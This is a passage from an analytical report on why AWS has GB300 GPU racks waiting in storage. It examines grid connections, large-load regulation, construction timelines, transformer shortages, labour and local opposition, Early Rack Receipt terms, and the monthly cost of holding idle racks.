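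AWS could also agree to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, in exchange for the utility connecting it sooner or charging it less. This arrangement is called flexible load. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they often have spare capacity the rest of the time. If a site had to shut down for 50 hours a year, it would lose less than 0.6% of its running time. Operators can pause some AI training jobs and resume them from a saved copy. They have less freedom to interrupt servers that answer customers' requests in real time, or services that contracts promise will run constantly. Flexible load also can't help a site that has no working connection.

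Finally, AWS can send the racks to another site. This is probably the quickest option if that site has enough electricity and a hall with liquid cooling, and it would cost little more than transport, but those halls may already be reserved for other racks. Moving a whole campus is much slower because the company has to start over with a request to another utility. Amazon asked Oregon's regulator for a different utility at the same sites. That would have let it keep the buildings, but the new utility would still have needed lines and substations.

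### Rules for large loads

Regulators are trying to connect big customers faster without passing the cost to other customers. These aims can conflict because a utility that demands more money and firmer commitments before building may take longer to sign a contract.

In the US, states have traditionally decided how utilities connect their retail customers, including data centers. Oregon is applying its POWER Act one utility at a time. In a presentation on the law, Moser and Stevens describe this approach as a way to avoid delay and duplicated work.

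The commission ruled on PGE first, in May 2026. Under the ruling, data centers must pay the specific costs of serving them and pay for emissions-free electricity, but they can lower their bills through efficiency and flexibility (Oregon Public Utility Commission, 2026). The commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) lists Amazon among the parties that signed an agreement in February settling some of the issues.

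The framework for PacifiCorp relies on individual agreements with data centers because the utility's territory is rural and spread out. It also adds a surcharge of one cent per kilowatt-hour for very large data centers, mainly to help poorer households reduce their energy costs. A site that drew 100 MW all year would pay about $8.8 million, which is small compared with the cost of the racks, so the surcharge is unlikely to stop AWS from building in the area. The framework gives Amazon and PacifiCorp clearer terms for a contract at Pivot and Gray, but the lines that those campuses need still have to be built.

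In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which requires customers that want 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure should help utilities identify duplicate requests. During a grid emergency, utilities must also be able to cut power to large sites that connect after 2025, so AWS can't treat all the power at a new Texas site as uninterruptible, whatever its contract allows in normal conditions.

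In October 2025, U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider standard rules for connecting loads above 20 MW, including faster studies for customers that accept curtailment. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Northern Virginia, to create new transmission services for large customers located beside power plants. Some of these services are interruptible, so a data center could start operating before the grid can guarantee its full supply.

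Most of Texas lies outside FERC's authority over transmission, so a company that builds in Virginia, Oregon and Texas faces different rules in each state. Faster studies would shorten only the early steps. PacifiCorp and Amazon had finished the study stage and signed the main supply contract for the Litespeed campus by May 2023, but the campus didn't get temporary power until more than two years later.

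## Building the data center and bringing it into service

A grid connection only brings power to the edge of a property. AWS still needs a building with working electrical and cooling equipment, and it starts paying for these long before they bring in revenue. In July 2026 Jassy told investors that Amazon begins spending on a data center two years before it can install servers, according to Duprey's *Amazon Is Spending Another $1 Billion on AI Data Centers* (2026).

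AWS has since said that adding a single room now takes about a year, down from about 30 months. It gave the figure at its re:Invent conference on 3 December 2026, as EconoTimes reports in *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. The year probably starts after AWS has land and permits, since PacifiCorp needed 21 months just to acquire the land and easements for Litespeed's power supply.

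### From a plot of land to a paying customer

A developer first needs a large plot near high-voltage lines and fibre-optic cables. If local zoning already permits data centers there, officials mainly check that the plans follow the rules. Otherwise the developer usually has to ask elected officials to rezone the land or grant a special permit, and residents can object at a public hearing. The developer also needs building permits and environmental permits, such as one for the exhaust from backup generators.

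Builders then level the site, pour the foundations and put up the shell (the frame, walls and roof), which resembles a warehouse with a strong floor. Most of the skilled work comes afterwards, when electricians install the switchgear, generators and UPS units, and plumbers and pipefitters connect pumps, outdoor coolers and coolant distribution units. Network crews bring in fibre along at least two separate routes, so one severed cable can't disconnect the site.

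Energisation is when the hall first receives live power. Commissioning follows, in which engineers test the power, cooling and network. They start each machine alone, then test each system under load, and finally run everything together. They don't need racks for this, because load banks, which are large electric heaters, draw power and give off heat much as servers would. In the final test, the engineers cut the grid supply to see whether the UPS carries the load until the generators start and whether the cooling keeps up. If something fails, they repair it and repeat the test.

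In a hall for GB300 racks, crews also have to flush the coolant pipes, because grit left from construction could block the narrow channels in the cold plates. They then check the pipes for leaks before any coolant reaches a rack worth $4 million.

Once the hall passes its tests, workers move the racks into position and connect them to power, coolant and the network. Technicians update the software and run heavy calculations to find faulty GPUs or cables, which are easier to replace before customers' jobs depend on them. AWS can then add the machines to the system through which customers rent them.

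Some of these jobs can overlap, but others have to wait for an earlier one to finish.

| Work | What has to come first | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and permits | Control of the land | Design, utility studies, orders for slow equipment |
| Shell | Permits and a level site | Factory assembly of electrical and cooling equipment, work on the substation |
| Electrical and cooling installation | A weatherproof shell, delivered equipment | Fibre to the site, cabling inside the hall |
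| Energisation | A working substation, transformers and switchgear | Remaining cooling and network work |
| Commissioning | Power and cooling | Assembly and delivery of the racks |
| Rack installation and testing | A commissioned hall | Setting up the network for customers |
| Release to customers | Racks and network links that pass their tests | Work on the next hall |

AWS shortened its schedule by overlapping more of this work. Factories now complete about half of the electrical and mechanical assembly while builders are still working at the site, according to EconoTimes. Commissioning is harder to overlap because engineers can't test a complete system until all its parts are in place. They can do some of the testing without the grid by running the hall on its backup generators. But air permits usually limit how many hours those generators may run, so they are a poor source of power for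 serving customers for months.

### Equipment that takes longer than the building

Large transformers can take far longer to arrive than a room takes to build. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* puts the wait for the large power transformers used in substations at 128 to 144 weeks, or roughly two and a half years, and the wait for switchgear at 45 to 80 weeks. Introl sells data center services, so it has some interest in making the shortage sound serious. Its figures also describe the general market, and a buyer of Amazon's size may get better terms.

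Backup generators and large chillers are also slow to arrive. In recent years, buyers have commonly waited a year or more for big generators. AWS's first production In-Row Heat Exchanger took 11 months, but later units should arrive faster because the factory has already set up production.

If AWS ordered a transformer on the day it started building a room scheduled to take one year, Introl's figures imply that the transformer would arrive about a year and a half after the room was due to open. AWS can therefore meet its one-year target only if it orders such equipment well in advance or builds the room where a substation already has spare capacity. A company that uses the same design at many sites can order transformers in bulk and decide later where each one goes, so it can avoid the wait that a developer with one unusual building faces.

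AWS projected that more than 20 rooms a week would enter service in 2026. If a quarter's worth of those rooms adds up to the 1.2 GW that Amazon gained in the last quarter of 2025, each room averages about 4.6 MW, close to Vertiv's 5 MW hall for 32 GB300 racks. This is only a rough estimate because the room count and the capacity figure come from different periods.

AWS also says it gains 750 MW of usable capacity a year at facilities it already owns by changing how it routes power and which machines it assigns to customers' jobs. That is more than the GB300 racks expected between August and December 2026 would need, which is about 660 MW. But the gain is probably spread over many older halls, in amounts too small to run a row of 135 kW racks, and not all of those halls have liquid cooling.

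Delays are common across the industry. More than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which cites research by the market intelligence firm Sightline Climate. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, so most of the troubled projects were still going ahead. Introl cites Sightline's projection that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 would be late.

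Observers differ on the main cause of delays. Industrial Info, which tracks industrial construction, wrote in July 2026 that supply-chain bottlenecks are the typical reason. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) adds labour shortages and slow permits. These causes also interact, since connecting switchgear requires both the equipment and an electrician.

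### Plumbers and electricians in West Texas

Amazon has had to pay for workers' housing in West Texas because it couldn't find enough plumbers and electricians there. Kalyanaraman told the September staff meeting that the workers would live there for two or three years, until the project was finished, according to Long Yue, citing Business Insider's account of the recording.

West Texas has cheap land and a lot of wind, solar and gas power, but its towns are small and far apart. A large campus can need more electricians than live within driving distance, so the company has to bring in workers and house them. Liquid cooling also requires more plumbers and pipefitters, because every row of racks needs pipework that an air-cooled hall doesn't.

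The housing fits a shortage of construction workers better than it fits a power infrastructure bottleneck at AWS, which is how Long Yue interprets it. Plumbers don't build transmission lines, and most electricians on a data center site work on the customer's side of the grid connection. If there are too few workers to wire a hall, staff might reasonably say it lacks available power, even when the grid connection is finished.

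The anecdote shows that Amazon expects the shortage to last, because housing for two or three years makes sense only if the company doubts it could hire enough local workers during that time. The anecdote doesn't show how late the project is, or whether any GB300 racks were waiting for it.

The shortage extends well beyond Texas. Introl puts it at 439,000 workers across the construction industry, including those who build houses and roads. Data centers compete with those projects for the same electricians.

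To increase the supply of skilled workers, Amazon plans to train up to 100,000 people a year at its skilled-trades centers by the end of 2028, for jobs with Amazon and its construction partners, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon's answer to data center backlash*. The program won't help much with the halls AWS needs in 2026 and 2027. Texas requires 8,000 hours of supervised work, about four years full time, to become a licensed journeyman electrician. Shorter courses can produce helpers and technicians sooner, but licensed electricians still have to supervise these workers.

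### Local opposition

The training centers are part of a larger programme, Built Together, which Amazon announced on 2 October 2026 in response to growing opposition to data centers. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, described the programme in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). He warned that local governments were considering more than 100 moratoriums (temporary or open-ended bans) on building data centers, and that these could cause the US to lose its lead in AI.

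News coverage of the post also attributed a second number, $68 billion, to Amazon. The headline of Uko's *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead* (2026), in Tom's Hardware, presents the figure as the company's warning, but the same reporter had already published it two weeks earlier in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

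The $68 billion figure comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), it is the estimated value of 45 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026. Both of Uko's headlines leave out the delays. The total therefore includes projects that may still open.

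That total was also lower than in the first quarter, when opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, the highest quarterly figure on record, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The drop doesn't necessarily mean opposition is fading, since a few very large projects can change the total a great deal.

Amazon has an interest in these numbers because it wants to build more data centers. Data Center Watch has a commercial interest too, since it sells its full second-quarter report and writes about political risk for the industry. Neither interest makes the figures wrong, but outsiders can't easily check the estimated value of each project.

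Garman's count of moratoriums is, if anything, low, because it covers only bans under consideration and many places have already adopted one. By August, more than 500 bans were in force or had passed, including over 150 that towns and counties approved in July, according to Burke's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* gives a lower figure of at least 100 localities. The figures probably differ because they use different dates and definitions, since a six-month pause in one township can count as a ban.

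The length of a ban matters more to a developer than the number of bans. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. A developer could spend six months waiting for a transformer anyway, but a ban through 2031 would send almost any developer to another county. Neither place had received a specific proposal. Officials in Independence County cited limits on the local water supply.

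On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year, according to S&P Global. By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay construction, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of projects, as Data Center Watch notes. As of 5 October, officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, objected to Amazon's plan for an 800,000-square-foot project on a former university campus, Osmonbekov reports.

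#### What opponents object to

Residents complain about rising electricity demand, heavy water use, noise, tax breaks for the companies and strain on local infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). In a Gallup survey that Fortune cites, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. Developers who try to avoid a grid delay can make the opposition worse, because on-site gas generators and new power lines also draw objections, as TechSpot points out.

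Secrecy is another grievance. Some developers have required local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning who wants to build or what tax breaks the company will receive. Garman said Amazon no longer uses such agreements with government agencies, according to *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the company also promised to publish its energy and water use every year.

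Garman disputes two of the main complaints. He says the average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 42 households, and that electricity prices are rising mainly because the grid is old. The water figure is a fair answer to claims that every data center uses millions of gallons a day, but it is less reassuring to a town in a dry region that expects a campus of many buildings. It also excludes the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Old equipment can be a major cause of rising electricity bills even if new data centers add to them. Residents are concerned about who pays for the extra lines and power plants.

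He also blames misinformation that foreign countries have spread in the US. In a PolitiFact article listed by Data Center Watch, experts said a similar claim by President Donald Trump about China was exaggerated. Local campaigns have plenty of domestic support. Data Center Watch counted 843 opposition groups in 49 states, and both Republican and Democratic states have passed restrictions.

#### The community fund

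Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years. It will cover what financial aid doesn't for some community college courses, including heating and cooling, fibre optics and IT. It will also pay to cut energy use in over 30,000 homes and at least 300 schools and other public buildings, according to Osmonbekov. Counties and local organisations will help decide what else the money pays for, which could include roads, parks and fire equipment.

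The promise works out at about $200 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of the $220 billion that Amazon plans to invest in 2026, or the price of about 50 GB300 racks. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon had already spent more than $1 billion in these communities over the previous three years, or about $330 million a year. The annual amount will therefore fall unless the new programme adds to existing spending or Amazon spends well over the minimum.

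Even so, the fund could be good value for Amazon if it prevents a few long delays. Unlike a tax break for the developer, it gives residents some direct benefit. But it can't address every objection, because benefits such as free college courses don't reduce generator noise or relieve a county's water shortage.

Local opposition probably explains few of the racks in storage in August 2026. Most opposition arises before construction, when a site is years from needing racks. If building takes two years, a hall due to open that month would have needed its permits by about 2024. Bans passed in the summer of 2026 are more likely to limit capacity in 2028 and later. Opposition could affect a site sooner if residents block a power line or substation that the site is waiting for.

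### Why one late part can leave finished racks waiting

The research firm Bernstein attributes the storage to timing, according to Long Yue. Power permits, cooling systems, electrical equipment, construction and computer hardware all advance at their own pace, so their schedules rarely line up perfectly. This explanation describes the industry in general and doesn't identify what went wrong at any AWS site.

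A hall can open only when all five of these are ready. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being on time, and a delay in one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all five are on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two out of three halls would open late. In practice, delays often share a cause. For example, a shortage of electricians can slow several jobs at the same site. This makes late sites somewhat less common, but the delays at those sites are worse.

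The following hypothetical schedule is for a hall of 32 GB300 racks, with months counted from the day the company orders a transformer. The transformer arrives six months late, and everything else goes to plan.

| Task | Planned month | Actual month |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits complete | 12 | 12 |
| Shell complete | 22 | 22 |
| Switchgear installed | 28 | 28 |
| Cooling installed | 29 | 29 |
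| Transformer delivered | 30 | 36 |
| Hall energised | 31 | 37 |
| Commissioning complete | 33 | 39 |
| Racks delivered | 33 | 33 |
| Racks installed and tested | 34 | 40 |
| First customer | 34 | 40 |

The racks arrive in month 33, as planned, but crews can't install them until month 39 because of one transformer. The 32 racks, worth $4 million each or $128 million in total, sit in a warehouse for those six months.

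Paying the other contractors to work faster wouldn't open the hall sooner. The switchgear could be eight months late without delaying the opening, because it would still be ready before the hall received power. Commissioning is the exception, because engineers could finish most of it before the transformer arrived by testing the hall on its backup generators. Crews could then start installing racks soon after energisation in month 37, and the first customer might begin in month 38 instead of month 40.

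Even if the local grid has electricity to spare, in month 33 this hall has space but no available power, as Business Insider reported of some AWS sites.

AWS could still send the racks to another hall if a suitable one is ready. At $4 million a rack, AWS's projected $3 billion a month would buy enough racks to fill about 23 halls of this size. More than 20 new rooms a week is about 87 a month, so AWS would need roughly a quarter of them for GB300 racks if all the rooms are about this size. It may need a larger share of the rooms it can actually use, because the weekly figure appears to cover AWS's rooms worldwide, while the emails concern US facilities, and many of the new rooms may be for Trainium chips or ordinary servers. If several suitable halls are late in the same month, AWS would have nowhere else to install the racks.

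## Deciding when to take delivery of the racks

A manufacturer can finish a GB300 rack months before the data hall meant for it has power. In the meantime, someone has to own and store a rack that isn't earning money. Under Early Rack Receipt, AWS takes on that responsibility earlier than it did before.

### Who owns a finished rack

Nvidia designs the GPUs, but other companies usually build them into servers, fit the servers into racks and test the result. Amazon (2026) describes one such factory in Socorro, Texas, where the manufacturer Wiwynn builds and integrates racks of Amazon's custom hardware. The announcement doesn't mention GB300 racks, but those also leave the factory fully assembled.

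According to TechSpot, AWS used to take ownership only when the finished racks reached a data center. Long Yue reports that Amazon paid only after crews had installed the equipment, and that suppliers carried the financing cost until then. These accounts may both be right, because a buyer can take ownership on delivery and pay later.

| Where the rack is | Old practice, according to TechSpot | Old practice, according to Long Yue | Early Rack Receipt |
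|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, but not yet at the data center | Supplier owns it | Supplier is waiting for payment | AWS owns it and has to pay |
| At the data center, but not installed | AWS owns it | Supplier is waiting for payment | AWS owns it and has to pay |
| Installed | AWS owns it | AWS pays | No further change |

The two accounts differ on who owned a rack that reached a data center in March but was not installed until June. In TechSpot's account, AWS owned it during those three months, while in Long Yue's the supplier was still financing it. In both, the supplier used to bear the cost of any wait before the rack reached the site, and AWS now bears it. None of the coverage specifies whether the handover happens at the factory or at the warehouse.

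An owner also risks losing money if the rack is damaged or stolen, or if a newer model lowers its value. AWS may not carry all of that risk, because US sales law lets a buyer and seller agree on who bears accidental losses. A supplier that runs the warehouse could still be liable for damage there. The terms of AWS's contracts are not public.

The old arrangement gave suppliers a reason to follow AWS's construction schedule. If AWS paid only after installation, a supplier that shipped racks to an unfinished hall had to wait longer for its money. Under Early Rack Receipt, the supplier can collect payment whether or not the hall is ready, so AWS has to do more itself to match deliveries to halls.

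According to Long Yue, Kalyanaraman's principle is that Amazon is better off spending capital as late as possible. AWS accepted these terms anyway because it feared losing scarce racks.

### The plan for three million GPUs

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, AWS (2026) announced that it would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs starting that year, including chips from the Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin. In August, Amazon said demand had exceeded its March expectations and that AWS would deploy another 2 million GPUs in 2027 and 2028. According to StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028*, these will come from the Blackwell Ultra generation, which includes the GB300, and from the Rubin and Rubin Ultra generations.

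Amazon and Nvidia call this a plan to deploy GPUs and haven't disclosed how much of it consists of firm purchase orders, though TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) calls it an order. The March plan has no end date. If each rack costs $4 million, the roughly $17 billion of deliveries that AWS staff projected for August to December 2026 would include about 306,000 GPUs, less than a third of the first million.

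The August plan for 2 million GPUs over 24 months requires about 83,000 a month, compared with the roughly 54,000 that $3 billion a month buys in GB300 racks. If AWS bought all 2 million in racks of 72, it would have to receive about 1,160 racks a month instead of 750. The actual number will differ because AWS also buys Nvidia GPUs for ordinary servers, and later racks may hold more GPUs.

The plan sets a number of GPUs rather than a dollar amount, so the power it needs depends heavily on which generation AWS receives. Two million GPUs in GB300 racks would need about 4.3 GW of site power. The same number in Vera Rubin racks, which draw about 250 kW each, would need about 8 GW with the same overhead. Amazon would add roughly 10 GW in two years if it kept up its pace from late 2025. The plan therefore looks feasible in total, but the newer racks could take most of the new capacity, and AWS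 also needs power for Trainium and its other workloads.

### How scarce the racks are

Nvidia rations its products mainly by queue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that Nvidia doesn't raise its prices when demand rises. The queue gets longer instead, as South (2026) explains in *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA 'Never' Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*. Prices can still rise for other reasons, such as more expensive memory. But if Nvidia keeps to this policy, a buyer that gives up its place in the queue can't get it back by offering more money.

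A customer's place in line depends on more than its order date. SemiWiki forum member "user nl" posted a summary of the interview by the trade publication DigiTimes. It reports that Nvidia considers customers' forecasts and purchase orders, then whether their data centers are ready. Customers without finished infrastructure may get lower priority.

Billions of dollars' worth of racks have gone to AWS under that policy even though some of its sites lack power. Nvidia may judge AWS's readiness across all its sites, most of which presumably work. The policy could also discourage AWS from requesting a delay, because asking would show Nvidia that a site isn't ready, whereas AWS can accept racks into a warehouse without asking. Avoiding that disclosure would be a second reason for Early Rack Receipt, although nobody has reported it as AWS's motive.

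Many of the public statements about scarcity come from Huang, who benefits if customers buy quickly. In Amazon's August announcement, he said demand was "running ahead of every forecast". He told a Morgan Stanley conference that scarcity was "fantastic for us" because it forces buyers to choose the best product, according to PC Gamer's *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'*. His advice in 2025 seems to have been more restrained, based on PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang advises AI customers to 'pace themselves'*.

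Rental prices, which seem like more neutral evidence, cover only GPUs that are already running. Long Yue cites an index of the price of renting a B200, an earlier Blackwell GPU, from companies other than the largest clouds. It stood at $6.01 an hour in October 2026, up from $4.29 at its January low and close to the March record of $6.11. These prices would stay high no matter how many racks were sitting in warehouses without power.

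AWS's decision to pay early is better evidence that racks themselves are scarce, because paying early ties up billions of dollars. The decision shows that AWS feared losing racks to other customers, but it doesn't show how often suppliers actually give a slow customer's racks to someone else.

Amazon also now expects demand to exceed AWS's capacity in 2027, although, according to Long Yue, Kalyanaraman told Jassy in 2023 that the shortage would be over before then. Having underestimated the shortage once, the company has good reason to hold on to any racks it can get.

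Scarcity can also lead buyers to order too much. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Huang needed customers to trust Nvidia to allocate chips fairly, or they might over-order. A buyer that needs 100 racks and expects to receive 70% of its order might ask for 143. If supply improves and the whole order arrives, it has 43 more racks than it needs. There is no direct evidence that AWS has done this.

### Why racks and halls get out of step

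Racks and the halls that house them follow different schedules. Huang told Patel that customers can count on a new generation of Nvidia chips every year, and that very large orders have to go through a planning process. Fortune reported that he had earlier said cloud companies know Nvidia's roadmap, including timing and quantities as far as Nvidia can predict them. They can therefore plan their purchases in some detail well before the racks exist.

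Nobody can plan a data center hall as precisely, because plans for chips can change faster than halls can be built. AWS tripled its announced GPU plans in five months, and adding a hall takes it more than twice as long, even at its new, faster pace. If Amazon starts spending on a data center two years before it installs servers, it began spending on the halls due to open in August 2026 in about August 2024. Nvidia announced the GB300 about seven months later, in March 2025.

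Halls also often open late and rarely open early, so a company that schedules its racks for the planned opening will regularly have some waiting. If AWS receives 750 racks a month for 23 halls, and a third of those halls open three months late, about 250 racks from each month's deliveries wait three months. After a few months, AWS always has about 750 racks in storage, worth $3 billion, even though two-thirds of its halls open on time.

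AWS could shrink that pile by scheduling every delivery three months later, but then the halls that opened on time would stand empty for three months.

A year's delay can also mean that the GB300 racks AWS bought for a hall are a generation old when it opens. AWS could install Vera Rubin racks instead, but a hall with enough power for 32 GB300 racks could run fewer than 20 of the newer ones and might need new electrical connections and pipework.

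### Store, defer, move or install in part

Early delivery can secure scarce supply but leave expensive equipment idle, according to IBTimes UK. Storing racks works best when a hall is almost ready and replacements would take a long time to arrive. If a warehouse serves several sites, AWS can send the racks to whichever hall opens first. Storage is a poor choice if none of the halls has a reliable opening date, or if the racks fit only one of them.

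A simple calculation shows how much the opening date matters. Suppose that leaving a powered rack position empty costs AWS five times as much per month as storing a rack. Suppose also that the hall opens in three months, and that if AWS defers delivery and loses its place in the queue, the replacement racks arrive six months after the hall opens.

- Storing a rack costs 3 units, one for each month.
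- Deferring costs 6 × 5 = 30 units if AWS loses its place, and nothing if it doesn't.

Storing is therefore cheaper if the chance of losing the place is above 10%. If the hall is a year away, storing costs 12 units and is cheaper only if the chance is above 40%. These numbers are invented, but a team can't make the comparison without knowing whether the hall will open in three months or twelve.

Deferring delivery is better when a hall is far from ready, especially if a new generation of chips is due before the hall opens. AWS could ask the supplier to hold its place in return for a deposit, which would cost less than buying the racks. But the supplier has little reason to agree if another customer would pay in full today. If AWS loses its place and the hall opens on time, the hall will sit empty, and AWS could also lose some of the electricity if its contract is use-it-or-lose-it.

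AWS can also send racks to a different site if one has spare power and a suitable hall. It has more sites to choose from because its cooling design for the GB200 lets liquid-cooled racks share a building with air-cooled network and storage equipment.

Leasing space in another company's data center helps if the landlord has a suitable hall ready. But few older halls are suitable, and a landlord may want a lease of many years even if AWS needs the space for only a few months. AWS would also have to connect the building to its network and bring it up to its security standards.

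Racks could also go to a customer's building. In December 2025 AWS launched AI Factories, which puts dedicated AWS systems inside customers' existing data centers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This suits a government or large company that has spare power and wants machines for itself, but it doesn't help AWS serve the thousands of customers who share its cloud.

Moving racks is the wrong choice when a customer needs them all in one place. A company that has reserved several thousand GPUs to train one model needs fast links between them, so AWS can't put half of them in another state. Some customers also have to keep their data in a particular country or region.

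Installing only some of the racks makes sense when a hall receives its power in stages. If a 5 MW hall has only 2 MW at first, AWS could install 12 of the hall's 32 GB300 racks with their support equipment and rent them out while the other 20 wait for power. It would also find faults in the cooling or network before the hall was full. Operators can also run more racks on the same supply by limiting the power each GPU draws, though each rack then works more slowly.

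Installing a few racks makes less sense if the customer can't start until the whole cluster is running. It can also slow down the rest of the project, because electricians have to work more carefully around live equipment and engineers can't cut the power to test the hall without interrupting paying customers.

AWS can combine these options, for instance by filling the part of a hall that has power, storing enough racks for the next stage and deferring delivery of the rest. A sale and leaseback, such as the $8 billion deal that Deutscher (2026) covers in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*, changes who owns the chips but doesn't give them power, so it can't replace any of these options.

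### What sound staging requires

Amazon defends staging as normal practice, and it can be. Good staging starts by assigning each rack to a specific hall, and preferably to a position in it. Halls differ in their power connections, pipework and network layout, so a rack assigned only to "Virginia" may not fit the first hall that opens there.

Each destination hall needs a forecast of when it can power the racks, which depends on commissioning as well as the date in the utility contract. A useful forecast gives a likely date and a late one, and somebody updates both when a transformer is delayed. The warehouse manager can then work out how much space to rent and which racks should leave first.

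The racks need a clean, dry and secure building with a stable temperature. Moisture can condense on cold electronics when workers move them into a warm room. Coolant left in the pipes can freeze or corrode the metal, so manufacturers often drain liquid-cooled equipment before shipping it. At $4 million each, 100 racks are worth $400 million, so the owner has to guard and insure them.

Warranty terms matter more when AWS takes ownership early. If a three-year warranty starts at the handover, six months in a warehouse uses up a sixth of it before the rack is in use. AWS could negotiate for the warranty to start at installation. It should also have the racks tested before it accepts them. Otherwise, if a rack fails when technicians first turn it on, AWS and the supplier could dispute whether the fault arose at the factory or in storage.

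Finally, the company needs a plan for reassigning racks: who has the authority to move them, which other halls could take them, and when the decision is due. For example, if a hall's power date slips by more than two months, its racks could automatically become available to other sites.

The team in the August email had no forecast for installing its racks, so it didn't know when it would have power for them, or perhaps even where they would go. Without dates, a team can't tell how much storage it needs or whether a rack has waited long enough to justify sending it elsewhere.

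Sunil notes that the email described the situation at the time, when Early Rack Receipt was new. If the warehouses were near the final sites, AWS may have known which campus the racks were for without knowing which hall would be ready or when. Another team may have had the dates and not passed them on, in which case AWS could have fixed the problem by sharing a schedule. If nobody had the dates, AWS was agreeing to buy about $3 billion of racks a month without knowing how long it would have to store them.

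## What it costs to own racks that are not running

A rack in a warehouse ties up the cash AWS paid for it and earns no rent from customers. It also loses value as Nvidia releases faster chips. AWS has to pay to store it, and the warranty may already be running. These costs differ greatly in size, and adding them together would exaggerate the loss because some of them overlap.

### One rack for one month

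The cost of tying up cash in a rack depends on the company's cost of capital, which is the return its lenders and shareholders expect on their money. At $3.7 million per rack and an assumed cost of capital of 8% a year, tying up that cash for one month costs $3.7 million × 0.08 ÷ 12, or about $25,000.

Amazon can borrow for less than 8%. In July 2026 it sold five-year bonds that paid 0.55 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, according to *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026). If Treasuries yielded 4%, Amazon would pay 4.55%, or about $14,000 a month, to borrow the price of a rack. But shareholders take more risk than lenders and expect a higher return, so 8% is a reasonable figure for the combined cost of debt and equity.

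The lost rent is much larger. The October 2026 price of a B200 GPU-hour was $6.01 in the Silicon Data index that Long Yue cites. At that price, 72 GPUs rented for all 730 hours of a month would bring in about $316,000 before operating costs. Electricity would be a small part of those costs. A rack that needs 155 kW of site power would use about $8,000 of electricity a month at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

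AWS would probably earn less than $316,000. That figure assumes full use, but GPUs break down and sometimes sit idle between customers. The index covers short-term rentals and excludes the largest clouds, while AWS sells much of its capacity under long contracts, which usually have lower hourly prices. But the GPU in a GB300 rack is newer than the B200, has more memory and might rent for more. At January's low of $4.29 an hour, with the GPUs rented 80% of the time, a rack would bring in about $180,000 a month.

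The loss of value is harder to measure. Spreading $3.7 million evenly over five years gives about $62,000 a month, but a rack's resale value could fall suddenly when a new generation arrives. Older chips have held their value well so far. In a note of 16 October that Long Yue quotes, Rich Privorotsky, who heads a trading desk at Goldman Sachs, wrote that several older GPUs still commanded considerable rents, including the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. But those rents depend on a shortage of GPUs with power. If many delayed data halls opened at once, rents could fall, and owners of stored racks would have missed the highest rents.

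Nobody has published what AWS pays to store a rack. Suppose that space, climate control and guards cost $1,000 a month per rack, and insurance costs 0.5% of the rack's price a year. Storage would then cost about $2,500 a month per rack. If the warranty starts at handover and equivalent cover would cost 4% of the rack's price a year, each month in storage also wastes about $12,000 of warranty cover.

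| Cost of one stored rack | Basis | Amount per month |
|---|---|---|
| Cash tied up | $3.7 million at an assumed 8% a year | $25,000 |
| Rent forgone | B200 index price, full use, before operating costs | Up to $316,000 |
| Loss of value | Even decline over five years | $62,000 |
| Storage, insurance and warranty time | Invented rates | $15,000 |

The lost rent and the loss of value overlap, because a rack is valuable mainly for the rent it can earn. If newer chips will make a rack obsolete on a certain date, a month in storage lowers its value because it has one less month to earn rent.

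Buying a rack early causes only some of these costs. Suppose a hall will open in three months. Even if AWS waits until opening day to buy the rack, it earns no rent in the meantime, so that loss comes from the late hall. Buying early adds the cost of tying up cash, storing the rack and using up its warranty, which is about $40,000 a month on these assumptions.

Buying early can also save money when prices are rising, as they have been for memory. If the price of a GB300 rack rose by 1% a month, AWS would save $37,000 for each month it bought early, almost enough to cover the cost of holding the rack. If the price instead fell by 1% a month, the cost of buying early would nearly double.

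These figures help explain why AWS might accept racks before it can use them. At $180,000 a month in rent, leaving a powered position empty for one month costs as much as holding a rack for four and a half months. But holding a rack for a year costs about $480,000, or 13% of its price.

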